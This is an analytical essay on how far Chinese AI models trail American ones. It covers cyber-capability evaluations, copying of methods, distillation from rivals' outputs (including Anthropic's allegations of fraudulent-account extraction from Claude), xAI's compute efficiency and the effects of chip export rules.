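The gap between the models was clearer on longer and less familiar tasks. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got past step 28. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the program, whereas the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do, which may be more than the public can get them to do.

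Even so, the lag of downloadable models in cybersecurity may have narrowed. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Three months later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that it was six to seven months.

The smallest figure for the gap between the two countries is the 2.7% performance difference that Caixin Global (2026) quotes from Stanford's AI Index. A percentage like this can't be converted into time or compute, and near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in compute. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. By that rule, a model that scores 97.5% on a test could have needed 90 times the compute of one that scores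 95%.

### Inventing faster than richer rivals

According to Epoch AI, a lab with little compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying them, or learning from rivals' models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps such labs more than it helps labs with more compute.

Some analysts argue that a shortage of compute forces labs to be inventive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1 came out, argued that American controls were speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them efficiently. Epoch AI adds that a failed experiment with a new design wastes far more compute when the training run is many times larger, so the richest labs may prefer methods they know will work.

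Epoch AI nevertheless expects the rich labs to invent faster, because they can run more experiments, gain more from ideas that work best at large scale, and outbid poorer labs for researchers.

DeepSeek's behavior also counts against the scarcity argument. The company has been inventive, but when it got the chance to raise billions, it began planning a huge cluster of chips. And it publishes its methods, so richer labs can use them.

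### Copying what already works

A lab can save most of the cost of research by starting from what other labs have shown to work. Labs learn what works when researchers talk to each other and change employers, and sometimes the news that something is possible is enough to make other labs try it.

The best-documented case comes from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, but described its design only in outline. A small team of academics built their own version, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months and published it the same day DeepMind's full paper appeared. On a standard measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, RoseTTAFold scored 80% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

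Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, half as much as DeepMind. Epoch seems to assume that their 64 chips ran at the ordinary 16-bit speed. If the team made good use of the chips' special units, which are about four times as fast, the copy took more compute than the original. In either case, a university group largely reproduced a celebrated AI result without seeing the details.

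Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek and Moonshot both had one about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. Epoch AI has heard a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks. If true, a lab with more compute copied it much faster than DeepSeek and Moonshot did. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real delays were probably longer for all three labs.

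Even a lab that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, and at the recent pace the frontier would advance 3.5 points in that time. In practice, labs that copy don't learn every detail, and MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on experiments.

Labs with more compute also borrow ideas from labs with less. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have released products built on Chinese models. Copying explains why followers seldom fall far behind, but because it goes both ways, it favors the lab with less compute only slightly. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

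### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation is the one method that clearly helps the poorer lab more, because a lab that already has the best model has no better model to learn from. In the original technique, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A company that can only buy access to a rival's model usually sees just the text, so it trains on large numbers of that model's answers, a practice people now also call distillation.

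DeepSeek showed how well training one model on another's output can work by training several of Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples (roughly 4 billion tokens) generated with R1.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
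| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest distilled model kept most of R1's ability on MATH, but it kept almost none on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%. Distillation seems to pass on a way of working through problems much more easily than knowledge.

Distillation also saves less compute than it appears to. By the usual rule of thumb, training the 32-billion-parameter model on R1's examples took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tiny fraction of what V3 took. But Alibaba had already trained that model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly as much compute as V3. Distillation replaced only the reinforcement learning, which had taken DeepSeek little compute anyway, so the model still depended on the much larger pretraining stage.

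Across a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. It cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on its effect. Epoch AI also cites OpenAI's small models. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, but GPT-5 mini scores more than four points lower on Epoch AI's index, a gap equal to about four months of progress. If a follower's model learned from GPT-5 as well as GPT-5 mini did, it would seem nearly as good in conversation but still be months behind.

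A model trained on a stronger model's outputs also needs its own reinforcement learning to work reliably as an agent, and the stronger model's owner can cut off access. If a lab keeps its best model private, rivals can train only on the outputs of its weaker ones.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

Anthropic says that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports. MiniMax accounts for more than 13 million of them. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be over 100 billion tokens, at least 25 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder.

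DeepSeek says the answers from OpenAI's models in V3's training text got there by accident. Outsiders have tried to work out whether one model was trained on another's outputs by looking for phrases that one model uses unusually often and checking which other models share them. Judging by such phrases, DeepSeek seems to have switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's at some point. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

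According to The Decoder, K3's poor results in cybersecurity fit the accusation that it learned from Claude. Such a model would pick up little about hacking if Claude refused to help with it. But this is weak evidence, because Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into web design.

If Anthropic's counts are right, they are a reason not to attribute too much to distillation. DeepSeek and Moonshot together had only about a quarter as many exchanges as MiniMax, yet Moonshot has the strongest Chinese models. Either a small amount of good material is enough, or Moonshot's success comes mostly from other factors. The counts include only the accounts Anthropic detected, and Anthropic, as a competitor, has an interest in making the accusation.

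### Labs that had compute and used it badly

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides the clearest evidence against the view that compute alone drives AI progress. These are Epoch AI's scores and training compute estimates for models from 2025.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
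| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version (Alibaba) | July | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much compute as R1 and scored slightly lower. V3 is the fairer comparison, because R1 uses long reasoning and the tested version of Grok 3 apparently did not. Grok 3 beat V3 by two points with about 100 times the compute, when a hundredfold increase should have added 30 points. Grok 4 did better, but in the same month an Alibaba model came within about two points of it with a hundredth of the compute. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but no plausible error would account for a difference that large.

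What a lab does with its chips can therefore matter as much as a hundredfold difference in their number. This strongly supports the claim that methods matter. It gives weaker support to the claim that exceptional people do, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI all did much better than xAI, so competent use of compute does not seem to be rare. A new company with enough chips could still buy its way close to the frontier. xAI started in 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 was level with o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Meta later bought its way close to the frontier too, with chips and expensive recruits.

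The record of the Chinese labs is evidence against the view that talent alone drives AI progress. For two years, several of them have had staff good enough to match American models from a few months earlier with a fraction of the compute, but none has produced the best model in the world. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, one of the leaders of Z.ai, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". He may have reason to ask for more support, but the remark also reflects badly on his own products. Newer figures for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro suggest that the gap in months has since narrowed. Moonshot achieved this partly by building a bigger model, K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4-Pro.

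### What would happen if the leaders stopped

This comparison also can't show how fast a Chinese lab would progress without anyone to follow. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) attribute what Chinese models can do partly to Chinese chips, researchers and data, and partly to the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, returning staff, espionage and the use of American models for research.

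A lab that relied entirely on borrowing from the leaders could stay five months behind them for years, and so could a lab that invented everything itself. The two would differ only if the leaders slowed down, in which case the borrowing lab would stop soon after them and the inventing lab would overtake them. The factor of 3 that the poorer labs seem to gain could come mostly from skill or mostly from borrowing, and the scores are compatible with either.

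A change in chip supply would be more informative, because it alters a lab's compute but not its staff. One began on 19 November 2026, when an American rule started requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Before then, Chinese labs could legally use Nvidia's best chips by renting them abroad.

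The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. Even if each new model were still as close to the frontier at release, the extra six months between releases would add three months to the average lag. Moonshot would have the same researchers, so the company evidently believes that compute sets its pace, though it has an interest in exaggerating the harm.

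DeepSeek may be better prepared. TechNode reported in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle a substantial part of the live traffic for V4.1-Flash. Serving users is easier to move to weaker chips than training is, because each copy of the model needs only a small group of them. Every Nvidia chip this frees can go to research. The rule had been in force for barely two weeks by then, so it could not have affected any model that a Chinese lab had released.
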